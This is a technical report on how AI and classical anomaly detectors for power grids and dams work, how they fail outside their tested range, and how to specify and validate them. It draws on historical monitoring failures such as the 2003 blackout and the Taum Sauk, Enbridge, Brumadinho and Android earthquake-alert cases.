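# Validating AI anomaly detection in power grids and dams: safe failure and the evidence required

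## How anomaly detection works in power grids and dams

An anomaly detector is software that compares sensor readings with the behaviour engineers expect of healthy equipment and flags departures, so that somebody can investigate them before they lead to a blackout or a dam breach. Power companies use detectors to monitor voltages, power flows and transformer temperatures. Dam owners use them to monitor water pressures, leakage and small movements of the structure. For decades, engineers defined expected behaviour with fixed limits or simple statistical formulas. Increasingly, they use models fitted to years of past data, which can be accurate on ordinary days but wrong during the rare events they are meant to detect.

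### From sensor to action

A piezometer in a borehole in a concrete dam's foundation measures water pressure. This pressure matters because water pushing up from below offsets part of the weight that holds the dam in place. *AI contribution to the monitoring and safety assessment of dams* (Nogara and Bolzon, 2026) lists piezometers among the usual instruments, along with pendulums for displacement, thermometers in the concrete, joint meters for cracks and flow measurements for seepage. An instrumentation technician maintains the piezometer and checks its calibration.

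A cable carries the signal to a small industrial computer at the dam, a programmable logic controller or remote terminal unit, which automation engineers program and maintain. The computer converts the signal to a pressure and sends the value to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which shows it to an operator in the control room. A database called a historian stores the value. Up to this point, the only check on the value, if any, is a simple high limit.

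The detector, built by a data scientist or a vendor's engineer, usually takes its data from SCADA or the historian. It computes a score for each new reading and raises an alarm if the score reaches the alarm threshold. At a dam, the alarm typically goes to a dam safety engineer, who first looks at the neighbouring instruments, asks the technician for a manual reading and sends someone to walk the drainage gallery. According to Nogara and Bolzon, a reading over its threshold leads to further investigation, more intensive monitoring or immediate action. Immediate action can mean lowering the reservoir, which the owner's management decides.

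Monitoring data on a transmission grid follow much the same path as at a dam, but there is less time to respond. Instruments at a substation feed a remote terminal unit, and some substations also have phasor measurement units, which send precisely time-stamped measurements many times a second. The alarm goes to a control room operator, who may have minutes to change the output of power stations, switch a line or call out a field crew. Dam engineers often have days, because a dam responds mainly to slow seasonal changes in water level and temperature.

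All this equipment is operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and sensors that monitor or run physical equipment. Learned models can run at almost any point along the path. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, some modern controllers run a small pre-trained model on the controller itself, while larger models work on SCADA or historian data. Large language models typically stay on the business network, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

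### Four kinds of detector

The oldest type of detector is a fixed limit. For example, if designers calculated that a dam's foundation is stable while the pressure beneath it stays below the equivalent of 40 metres of water, the controller might raise an alarm at 38. Such a limit requires an engineering calculation but no training data, and anyone can check it. But it doesn't account for other conditions, such as the reservoir level. A reading of 30 metres raises no alarm, even though it may mean that a drain has blocked if the reservoir is half empty.

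A regression model supplies that context. It predicts one measurement from the conditions that drive it, at a dam chiefly the water level and the season. The measured value minus the predicted value is the residual, and the rule for an alarm is often as simple as this:

|measured − predicted| > k × s

The alarm threshold is k × s, where s is the standard deviation of the residuals (measured minus predicted values) over a normal period and k is a multiplier that engineers choose. If s is 2 millimetres for a pendulum at the top of the dam and k is 3, the threshold is 6 millimetres. When the model predicts a displacement of 12 millimetres and the pendulum measures 19, the residual of 7 triggers an alarm, even if the displacement exceeds 19 millimetres every winter. Training the model takes several years of readings, covering the full range of water levels and temperatures, from a period when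 engineers judge the dam to have been healthy.

Such a model's errors are too large for it to pick out a one-millimetre movement from a single reading. In one comparison that Nogara and Bolzon cite, three types of machine-learning model had average errors of 1.8 to 2 millimetres. In another, the errors were 3 millimetres for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 3.8 millimetres for a neural network.

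Some faults show up only when readings from different instruments are compared. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a whole set of readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the set from them. After training on normal data alone, it rebuilds normal combinations well and unusual ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. For example, two pendulums in neighbouring blocks of a dam might always have moved together but today show 10 and 4 millimetres. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the network returns something like 9 and 8, and the error on the second pendulum sets off the alarm. The dam review describes work in which Nogara and Salazar fed an autoencoder all of a dam's displacement readings at each moment and tested it only on simulated damage. Checking the error for each instrument made the method more sensitive than using one overall figure,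 and also helped to locate the damage.

Gillioz, Dubuis and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on operational data from high-voltage grids and found that neural networks typically beat older techniques. They attribute this to the fact that whether a reading is anomalous depends strongly on context. For example, a power flow that is normal on a winter evening may indicate a problem at three in the morning. Methods trained without labels did remarkably well.

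A classifier, by contrast, learns from events that people have already labelled. Given the recorded waveform from a line that has just tripped, it might output "one wire shorted to ground" or "two wires shorted together". *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Paris session of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, summarises one such system. The system extracts features from the waveform, identifies the type of fault with high accuracy, and is meant for real-time use. A classifier has the advantage of naming the problem, but it needs labelled examples of every class, and it will usually give a new kind of event one of the existing labels, possibly "normal".

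### Why real failures are scarce in the data

Dam engineers have almost nothing comparable to the many short circuits, caused by lightning and trees, that grid engineers can label. Dams seldom fail, no two share the same shape and foundation, and an owner who notices a problem repairs it, which ends the record of how that problem develops. Much of the remaining data is confidential. Nogara and Bolzon report that public datasets are scarce and mostly show normal operation, with real anomalies or damage "rarely available", so researchers often test on simulations. One classifier in their review learned to recognise slipping abutments, the valley sides that support a dam, from a computer model in which the researchers had imposed the movement. Other studies insert brief jumps into the data, which look more like a faulty sensor than a failing structure.

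Grid operators have far more data, though much of it is of poor quality. ERCOT manages 90% of the electric load in Texas, and its 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed and difficult to access. Serious events that nearly brought a grid down are few too. A high score in a research paper therefore often measures how well a system finds artificial anomalies.

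### Errors, validated range and drift

A false alarm is an alarm when nothing of concern has happened. A missed event is a real event that triggers no alarm, or triggers one too late to act on. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed events but causes more false alarms. CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error. Alarm errors were a problem before machine learning. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, worked with real alarm data from the country's electricity market operator and built a tool specifically to find "chattering" alarms, which sound repeatedly from a single point for no good reason.

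A detector can raise few false alarms and still miss many anomalies. One elaborate autoencoder in the dam review had a precision of 0.996 and a recall of 0.48, which means that almost every alarm it raised was right but it missed more than half of the anomalies. An engineer who judged it only by its alarms would wrongly conclude that it worked very well.

Any such figure holds only within the validated range, the operating conditions for which there is test evidence that the detector works. If the reservoir stayed between 180 and 200 metres throughout the test period, a drought that lowers it to 165 metres takes the detector outside that range. The software will still produce scores, and the screen may look no different. There is some evidence, though from only two dam records, that simpler models cope better outside the range. In a study of three dams that Nogara and Bolzon discuss, the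 classical regression formula did comparatively well on the two records with strong trends and little data. They think this suggests the formula has an advantage when a model has to extrapolate.

Drift is a gradual change in the plant, the sensors or the environment that makes a model less accurate. For example, new solar farms alter the flows on a power line, and sensors slowly lose their calibration. Retraining on recent data is the obvious remedy, but at a dam it can hide slow deterioration, which is also a gradual change. If engineers refit the model every year, it may learn to treat a worsening leak as normal. This would be a silent failure, because the absence of alarms would look to users like normal operation.

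### Advice, alarm or automatic action

The consequences of a detector's errors depend on how its output is used. In an advisory role, a person weighs the output along with other information. For example, a maintenance planner might consider a list of generators with unusual vibration alongside the ordinary inspection schedule. If the list is wrong, the company may replace a part too early.

An alarm matters more when people must act on it, because they may have stopped looking for the trouble by other means. In *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand lists "alarms with defined operator response" as a layer of protection, alongside pressure relief devices and fire walls. The operator is part of this layer, so the alarm has to arrive early enough and stand out from other alarms, and the operator has to know how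 to respond.

In an automatic role, the detector's output operates equipment without human approval, for example by opening a breaker or closing a gate. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and it advises owners to limit active control without a human in the loop.

An anomaly detector meant to give advice can become an alarm without any change to its code. A dam owner who cuts inspections from weekly to monthly because the dashboard has been quiet is already using it as an alarm, and may not notice the change. Owners do better to choose the detector's role deliberately, along with the state in which a failure should leave the plant.

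### Safety functions and integrity levels

Once people count on a detector to prevent harm, it becomes part of a safety function, which brings a plant to a safe state or keeps it there. A safe state is one in which the risk is tolerable. Rausand divides an automatic safety function into sensors, a logic solver (usually one or more computers) and actuating items such as valves or brakes. A learned detector would do some or all of the logic solver's work.

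The usual measure of such a function is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. The required figure follows from a short calculation, which appears in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a page from the automation manufacturer:

probability of failure on demand = h / d

Here h is the rate of harmful events the owner can tolerate, and d is the rate of demands. If a dangerous condition arises once in 10 years and the owner can tolerate harm from it once in 2,000 years, the function may fail on at most 10/2,000, or 0.005, of demands.

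IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Rausand gives the following bands for "low demand" functions, which are called on no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as engineers run proof tests to find hidden faults.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Roughly one failure in |
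|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

The function in the example would need SIL 2. For functions that operate more often or continuously, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour instead. It also limits the SIL a design can achieve based on its redundancy and the share of its failures that are safe or detected, so a low probability of failure is not enough by itself.

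The autoencoder that missed 52% of anomalies would fall far short of SIL 1, the least demanding band on this scale, which allows a failure probability of up to 10%. The comparison is rough, because a detector can miss several odd readings and still catch the event they belong to, but the gap is large.

### Current use

In accounts from 2025 and 2026, learned models mostly advise. De Oliveira's group summarises a monitoring system in Puerto Rico whose optical sensors sample the electric field up to a million times a second. The system locates faults to within about 150 metres and detects anomalies before a fault occurs, which helps operators make decisions. Another summary, from the Nagano region of Japan, describes a learned voltage controller. Although it is not an anomaly detector, it shows how closely learned models are now involved in running equipment. Neural networks and random forests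 recommend settings while the grid is running, and the operating results show fewer switching operations with voltages still within their targets. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presents a tool that applies an AI model to SCADA alarms and runs on the operator's own premises.

In August 2025, ERCOT already used learned models to forecast the charge in the grid's batteries and the demand of large flexible loads, but it still relied on hand-written rules to catch errors in the data behind its market prices. The checking was slow, and some problems could go undetected for more than six months. A learned detector to replace the rules was in development.

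Dam owners have moved more slowly. WaterNSW, which owns most of the large water supply dams in New South Wales, replaced handwritten inspection sheets with a data system called DamGuard. Banzi, Askari and colleagues describe models that use decades of WaterNSW's seepage, pressure, water-level and rainfall records to give dam safety engineers more meaningful alarms. Across the field, however, Nogara and Bolzon found in 2026 that machine learning still had limited use in operational monitoring, and that owners kept to classical regression because it is robust and interpretable. In an international benchmark, one industrial contributor modelled displacement with an extended version of the classical formula and used neural networks only for leakage.

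## Failures of automated monitoring used outside its tested range

Few accidents involving learned detectors are on record so far, so the best evidence on how automated monitoring fails comes from older software and instruments. Investigators have documented five cases in some detail: the 2003 North American blackout, the breach of the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri in 2005, an oil spill in Michigan in 2010, the collapse of a mining dam near Brumadinho in Brazil in 2019, and the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, whose strength a phone-based warning system greatly underestimated. Published accounts mention no learned detector in any of them, but they are relevant because learned detectors depend on the same kinds of sensors, servers and operators. In most of the five cases, people kept relying on the monitoring under conditions nobody had tested it in, such as a frozen alarm program, a partly empty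 pipeline or a very large earthquake.

### Alarm software that stopped without notice

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from northern Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that it affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load. Parts of the United States were without power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

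The trouble began in the area served by FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Its operators relied on an energy management system, the control room software that gathers and displays SCADA data and raises alarms. An alarm was supposed to sound when a breaker opened or a voltage or power flow left its permitted range. Nobody can watch thousands of readings at once, so the operators assumed that if no alarm sounded, the grid was operating normally.

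The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14, according to the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. FirstEnergy's analysis suggests that the alarm program stalled while processing one event. New data piled up behind that event until the program's buffers overflowed. The rest of the system generally kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. Accurate readings therefore remained available on the operators' screens, but operators had to know to look for them.

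FirstEnergy's standby server did not help. When the main server failed at 14:41, the system automatically moved its programs to the standby, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The standby failed 13 minutes later. Both failures paged the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Alarms were still not coming in, but the staff believed they had fixed the problem because the startup checks showed every expected process running. They didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

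Other clues included screens that normally refreshed within three seconds but sometimes took as long as 59, and paper charts that kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid value. Investigators found no sign that any operator noticed the flat lines. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, telephoned about a line that had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. By then the broken alarm system was worse than having none, because the lack of alarms led people to reject correct information.

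At 15:05 the first of three major FirstEnergy lines touched an overgrown tree and tripped. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, an operator told the IT staff about the missing alarms. The investigators judged that by about 15:46 only cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have averted the blackout, and that even this may have been too late. The uncontrolled cascade began at 16:06.

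How much the software is to blame is debatable. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the industry body responsible for grid reliability, expressly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and points to the decisions of people and organisations. The task force counted the computer failures among the most important causes, along with the tree contacts. These views are compatible, because the trees would still have been too close to the lines if the alarms had worked, but the operators would have had about an hour to act between the first major line loss and the cascade.

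A simple fault-injection test, in which engineers deliberately introduce a fault to see how a system responds, would have exposed the weakness. They could have frozen the alarm program, left the server running and timed how long the operators took to notice. The task force pointed out that an alarm system can be set up to raise an alarm about its own failure, but FirstEnergy's was not. The company had some warning because the program had failed before, although FirstEnergy said it had never failed in this way. After the restart, a single test alarm and a call to the control room would have shown that the repair had not worked.

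The software used fixed limits and status changes, with no learned model. A learned detector running on the same server would have been just as vulnerable. If its scoring program stalls and the dashboard keeps showing the last score, the system looks normal to users.

### A state estimator left switched off

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated reliability across the region, was supposed to provide a second check on FirstEnergy's system. It ran a state estimator, which is software that fits a physical model of the network to the available measurements and calculates the voltages and flows everywhere, including where there are no instruments. Another program then calculated what would happen if any one line or power station failed. The estimator's model is built from engineering data and circuit equations rather than learned, but it depends on agreement between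 measured and modelled values in much the same way as a residual-based detector.

At about 12:15 the estimator's result had an unacceptably large mismatch. The model still treated an out-of-service line in Indiana as working because nobody had yet linked the line's status to it. An analyst corrected this and had good results by 13:07. While investigating, the analyst had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and then went to lunch without turning it back on.

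Colleagues discovered the omission at about 14:40. By then another line, in southern Ohio, had tripped. Its status was not linked to the model either, and the estimator again failed to find a solution. An engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but a MISO operator replied, wrongly, that it was in service. A telephone call to the neighbouring coordinator at about 15:29 confirmed that it was out. The estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. For nearly four hours, apart from the analyst's manual runs, MISO had lacked the tool for identifying which further line losses FirstEnergy's system could not withstand.

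The large mismatch at 12:15 was a fairly safe kind of failure because it resembled abstention, in which a detector reports that it cannot judge, and it led someone to look for the error. The switched-off trigger was more dangerous because nothing on the screen prompted anyone to act. A display of the time since the last valid solution, with an alarm after perhaps ten minutes, would have alerted operators to both failures. Engineers could have tested for the unlinked lines by removing each line in a simulation and checking that the estimator still solved. The region was depending on tools that MISO itself regarded as still under development.

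### Loose level sensors at Taum Sauk

Taum Sauk was a 408-megawatt pumped-storage plant. At night its pumps filled a reservoir on top of a mountain, and by day the water ran back down through turbines. Filling was automatic, so the plant depended on level sensors to stop the pumps in time. On 14 December 2005 the pumps kept running after the reservoir was full. Water poured over the wall and eroded it, and a section 213 metres wide gave way.

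More than 4.5 billion litres of water flooded a state park. Courthouse News reported that the flood swept away the park caretaker's house and injured the family of five, but killed nobody. The owner, AmerenUE, paid $40 million for the clean-up.

Since the reservoir was relined in 2004, the plant had measured its water level with three pressure sensors lowered into a protective plastic pipe. Such a sensor measures the level from the weight of water above it. If it comes loose and drifts up by a metre, its reading is a metre too low. The control system averaged the three readings, which helps when one sensor goes wrong but does little when their shared mounting comes loose and they all move together.

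The plant's backup probes near the top of the wall were meant to stop the pumps when water reached them. On the morning of the breach, the water never reached them because they were set too high. The main sensors were also useless, for a different reason. According to the Southeast Missourian's *PSC Taum Sauk collapse was Ameren management failure*, a plant manager and a contractor had moved the probes a year earlier.

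In this case people knew about the fault. Water had already gone over the wall on 25 September and dug trenches a foot deep in places at the base of the reservoir. On 7 October the plant's superintendent emailed at least ten colleagues to warn that the broken gauges could cause an overflow. The managers thought temporary fixes were enough and kept the plant open, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Documents show Ameren's new dam safety chief didn't report problems*. The company did not tell the federal regulator. Staff of the Missouri Public Service Commission concluded that the company had known for more than two months that the sensors were unreliable, and called the breach "entirely avoidable", Water Power Magazine reported. An engineer whom the owner hired to investigate listed the design and upkeep of the instruments and controls among the key causes.

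An independent measurement would have revealed the drift. After the breach, investigators compared the sensor readings with those of a pressure sensor in the penstock, the large pipe that carries water between the reservoir and the turbines. Operators can also check the level against pumping time. If the pumps have moved enough water to raise the level by 20 metres and the sensors show a rise of 19, either water is escaping or the sensors have moved. The probes needed both a wetting test, to check that they stopped the pumps, and a survey of their height against the lowest point of the wall, to check that water would reach them before it overflowed the wall.

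The monitoring system used no learned model, and adding one might not have helped. A model trained on data from after the sensors came loose would have learned the false levels as normal. A model trained on earlier data that included pumping records could have flagged the mismatch between those records and the reported levels. Even then, someone would have had to stop the automatic filling, which managers had already declined to do after a plain written warning.

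### Leak alarms explained away

An organisation can also ignore a detector that works, as Enbridge did when its Line 6B spilled oil. This 30-inch pipeline ruptured in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, during the last stages of a planned shutdown. The control centre did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) estimated that 843,444 gallons of crude oil were released and that the cost had exceeded $767 million by the time of its report. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil, and nobody died.

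Enbridge's leak detection software relied on a material balance, which compares the oil entering the pipeline with the oil leaving it, allowing for what the pipe holds. A persistent shortfall suggests a leak. The software raised alarms consistent with a rupture that evening and the next day, but staff attributed them to column separation, a condition in which part of the pipe is not full of liquid. When pumping resumes, the oil has to fill the gap first, so for a while less comes out than goes in, and the figures look much like those from a leak.

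The staff had reasons to prefer the harmless explanation. Column separation had occurred three times on Line 6B in the previous 12 months, most recently about a month before the rupture. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, estimates that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false and adds that detection is many times harder when a line isn't full. If his rule of thumb, which wasn't measured on Line 6B, is roughly right, an operator who ignored every alarm would be correct about 99% of the time but would miss every leak.

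Their mistake became far more damaging when they restarted the pumps, first at 4 a.m. for an hour and again at 7:10 a.m. for at least 45 minutes (Michigan Public, 2012). NTSB found that 81% of the spilled oil entered the pipeline during these restarts. That is about 683,000 gallons, so roughly 160,000 would have escaped if the pumps had stayed off. The staff saw large differences between the amounts of oil going in and coming out, but kept blaming column separation. A supervisor had already approved a third restart when an outside caller reported the oil at 11:17 a.m.

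The two explanations predict different patterns of oil loss. A gap has a limited volume, so the shortfall should shrink and disappear as oil fills it, while a rupture keeps losing oil for as long as the pumps run. The amount lost during the restarts would have filled about three and a half miles of the pipe. On a 293-mile line, a gap of that size may have seemed possible, which could partly explain why the staff persisted. They needed a limit, set in advance, on how much missing oil they could attribute to a gap before they had to shut the line and send someone to look.

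The NTSB blamed the long delay on inadequate training, and Canada's National Energy Board found that staff had not followed approved procedures. The obvious test is an exercise in which trainers simulate a rupture during a shutdown, with alarms that could also indicate column separation, and check whether the team stops pumping. Testing the software alone would have missed the problem, because it worked as a detector and raised its alarms. The safety function as a whole, which includes the operators, failed for 17 hours. There is no indication in the findings that a learned model was involved.

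### A dam that showed no significant change

A tailings dam holds back the wet, finely ground rock left over from mining. Dam I, at a Brazilian iron ore mine owned by the company Vale, stood nine kilometres from Brumadinho. At about 12:28 p.m. on 25 January 2019, it collapsed suddenly and sent a fast, deadly mudflow down the valley. The Construction Index's *Expert panel releases report on Brazilian dam collapse* (2019) puts the death toll at almost 300.

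Engineers monitored the dam with survey markers along its crest, inclinometers to measure movement inside it, ground-based radar to watch its face and piezometers to measure water pressure inside. These instruments were meant to show movement or rising water pressure early enough for people to act. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, found that none of these methods had detected any significant deformation or change before the collapse. Video from a drone flight seven days earlier showed no signs of distress either. A landslide blog hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2020) called this a great surprise and inferred that the failure was extremely brittle.

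The panel attributed the collapse to flow liquefaction, in which loose, water-filled material abruptly loses its strength and behaves like a liquid. A dam in this condition can be close to failing while it stands almost still. The instruments measured changes in the dam but did not directly measure its reserve strength, so steady readings did not mean it was safe.

In an appendix, the Expert Panel lists instruments that were inactive or inoperative, and it left out some piezometer, water-level and flow data that it judged unreliable, so the dam was less closely monitored than the list of equipment suggests. Vale also had reasons for concern that did not depend on detecting a change. Lindsay Newland Bowker, a critic quoted in The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel*, points out that the company's senior geotechnical engineer had stopped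 the dumping of tailings and ordered an aggressive programme to drain the dam because its water level was high.

The published accounts mention no learned detector at Dam I. One trained on the dam's ordinary readings would probably have reported normal conditions until very late, because the panel did not find the kind of changes such a detector is designed to detect. A search of the records after a collapse may well turn up a faint trend, but a trend is useful as a warning only if it differs clearly from trends at dams that did not fail.

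No test of the alarm software would have exposed this weakness, because it was in what the instruments could measure. Engineers can look for such a weakness by simulating the collapse they fear and calculating what each instrument would show in the days and hours before it. If the calculated readings stay within their usual scatter, no alarm threshold will provide a warning. The owner then has to protect people another way, such as by strengthening or draining the dam, or by keeping people out of the mudflow's path.

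### An earthquake far larger than the estimate

Google's Android earthquake alert system, though not part of a grid or dam, is the clearest example of a detector that handled ordinary events well but failed in a rare, extreme one. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains that stationary phones use their motion sensors to detect an earthquake's fast first waves, then send a signal and a rough location to a server. The server combines the signals from many phones to estimate the earthquake's location and size. It then sends a "BeAware" alert for light shaking or a "TakeAction" alert, which fills the screen and plays a loud sound, for anything stronger.

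At 04:17 on 6 February 2023 an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck south-eastern Turkey, where the system was live. Its estimate was between 4.5 and 4.9. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, and the energy released grows with magnitude as follows:

energy ratio = 10^(1.5 × difference in magnitude)

An error of 2.9 to 3.3 units therefore means the earthquake released roughly 20,000 to 90,000 times as much energy as the estimate implied.

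The system sent only 469 TakeAction alerts, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, although ten million people were close enough to have received one and could have had up to 35 seconds of warning. About half a million people got the weaker alert, which does not override a phone's "do not disturb" setting and was unlikely to wake anyone. The system sent 8,158 TakeAction alerts for a second large earthquake later that day. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people. Nobody can say how many of them a louder alert would have saved, since many were asleep in buildings that collapsed.

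Google's developers later published *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) in *Science*. It covers three years of operation in which the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month. Google traced the 2023 failure to three faults, which The Decoder summarises in *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*. The algorithm looked at too short a stretch of data, it included too many phones with noisy sensors, and the weaker alerts made phones vibrate, which disturbed the measurements the system needed.

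Using only a short stretch of data does little harm in a small earthquake, which is soon over. A very large one keeps growing for tens of seconds, so its opening can resemble that of a much smaller event. Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton (2024) also note in *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* that a useful warning has to go out before the earthquake reaches its final size. They report that a different smartphone network gave some people up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking in the same earthquake. This suggests that phones could pick up enough of the signal, and that much of the problem lay in how Google's system processed it.

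Google lengthened the analysis window from 10 to 30 seconds, became more selective about phones and stopped the weaker alert from making them vibrate. In a new simulation of the first earthquake, the revised algorithm generated ten million TakeAction alerts. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports that its magnitude estimate was still only 4.6 after 6.3 seconds but rose to 7.4 after 24 seconds. The revised version therefore starts with nearly the same error and corrects it as more data arrive.

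That result is encouraging but limited, because the developers had changed the algorithm with this earthquake in mind. An independent test needs large earthquakes that they did not use. Stogaitis reports a first alert after eight seconds in a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Turkey in April 2025, but that earthquake released about 250 times less energy than the one in 2023. A large earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025 was a better test, but Google had released no data on the system's performance there when The Decoder's article appeared.

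Average accuracy did not reveal the problem. Stogaitis gives the median error of the system's first magnitude estimates as 0.50, falling to 0.25 over three years. Most earthquakes are small, so the median would barely change even if the system misjudged every earthquake above magnitude 7.5. Developers could have found the short window before launch by running the algorithm on recorded or simulated data from very large earthquakes. Finding the vibration fault required a test with real phones that both received alerts and supplied data, because the phones in a recording don't respond to alerts.

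The failure lasted less than a minute for users, but it did not become public for more than two years. In 2023, Google had told the BBC that the system "performed well". The Decoder describes the system as based on classic signal-processing rules, to which Google was adding AI forecasting, so this was not a failure of a learned detector. It is still the closest parallel to a learned detector working outside its validated range, because the software kept producing plausible estimates that were badly wrong.

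### Why learned detectors are missing from the record

As of early December 2026, no widely known public investigation has attributed a grid or dam disaster to a learned detector. This is only weak evidence that such detectors are safe. Their role is still mostly advisory, serious emergencies are rare, and there is no public count of how many detectors are in service or how many real emergencies have occurred while they were in use. Without those figures, a failure rate cannot be calculated from the absence of reported disasters.

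Reporting of AI incidents is also limited. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that infrastructure operators had no clear guidance on what counts as an AI incident, which incidents to report or whether the existing channels for cyber incidents were sufficient. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that New York's utility regulator launched an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities only on 17 September 2026. The regulator also took up a requirement for reports twice a year, which *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) describes as one of the first of its kind in the country. Operators are adopting AI before such rules are in place, and *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that adoption is outpacing the ability to protect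 against the risks.

Even a thorough investigation could overlook a learned detector's part in an accident, because an event the detector misses leaves no alarm in the log. To identify the miss, investigators would need the detector's scores, its input data and the exact version of the model that was running. An owner who treats the detector only as an aid may have kept none of these. Investigators might then attribute the accident to operators who failed to recognise abnormal conditions, which is close to what investigators wrote about Line 6B.

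The table sets each case against its kind of failure, with the 2003 blackout divided into its two parts.

| Case | Kind of failure | How long it lasted | Test likely to have exposed it | Learned model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout: alarm software | Silent failure: the program stalled and the lack of alarms looked normal | 88 minutes before operators told IT staff | Freeze the program and time the operators' response | No |
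| 2003 blackout: state estimator | Automatic runs left off; wrong line status in the model | Nearly 4 hours | Turn off the trigger; remove each line in a simulation | No, a physical model |
| Taum Sauk, 2005 | Wrong input from loose sensors; backup probes set too high | More than 2 months | Compare the level with an independent measurement; survey the probes | No |
| Enbridge Line 6B, 2010 | Correct alarms explained away | More than 17 hours | Simulate a rupture during a shutdown, with the control room team | None reported |
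| Brumadinho, 2019 | No significant change in the readings before a sudden collapse | Unknown | Calculate what the instruments would show before such a collapse | None reported |
| Android alerts in Turkey, 2023 | Extreme event badly underestimated | Under a minute; more than 2 years until publication | Replay very large earthquakes; run a live test with phones that receive alerts | No, signal-processing rules |

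## Deciding the detector's role and how it should fail

Engineers can test a detector only if someone has defined what it is supposed to do. If a dam owner asks for software that "finds anomalies in our data", no test can show that it has failed, because nobody has said which events it must catch or how early. The owner needs to write down those events, the warning time, the operating conditions covered, who acts on an alarm and what else protects the plant.

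### Writing down the job

The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) recommends starting from the hazards rather than the data. A dam owner who starts from 30 years of pendulum readings will easily end up with a displacement detector, even if the dam is most likely to fail through internal erosion, in which seeping water carries soil out of an embankment.

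Dam engineers already have a method for describing hazards, set out in *Potential Failure Mode Analysis*, a chapter from a US federal manual on dam risk. A team that includes operating staff describes each possible failure from its trigger, through every intermediate step, to the release of water. "Piping through the embankment" is too vague, so the team would describe how soil from the core washes into the gravel beside it, a pipe forms back towards the reservoir, the flow widens that pipe and the crest collapses into it.

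Whoever specifies the detector can use such a description to identify which instrument would respond at each step. In the chapter's example, detection would be hard because coarse rock on the downstream side would hide the seepage, and rain often masks the flow at the measuring weir. Once erosion breaks through the core, the reservoir could empty in less than an hour, so a detector on that weir is useful only in the slow early phase. The weir normally passes about 38 litres a minute, so the detector's job might be to flag a rain-corrected increase of 5 litres a minute that lasts three days.

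The warning time depends on the people who have to act. The Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that runs many western dams, works through an example in *Operational Risks* (2019) of a remote arch dam with a doubtful abutment. The dam's instruments send data every 15 minutes to a control centre, where operators telephone the sheriff and the Forest Service. A flood would reach the nearest campground in about an hour. Waiting for data could take 15 minutes of that hour, and a deputy's drive to the valley another 30.

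The risk team put the chance of detecting a dam failure at about 80% and the chance that operators would then order an evacuation at 90%, but it gave only even odds of reaching the campers in season. Over the whole year, the chance of complete success was a little over 50%. For the camping season, multiplying the team's figures gives about one in three, and a perfect detector would raise that only to about 43%. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that the owner would gain more from a siren at the campground than from better software.

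The job description should therefore name the person who acts and what that person may do without asking. At the arch dam, operators could start an evacuation on their own authority. The job description should also list the other layers of protection. Rausand counts a layer as independent only if no common cause can disable it along with another layer. A detector that reads the same level sensors as the automatic pump stop is therefore not independent of it, and adds little protection when those sensors are wrong.

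### Looking for hazards beyond broken parts

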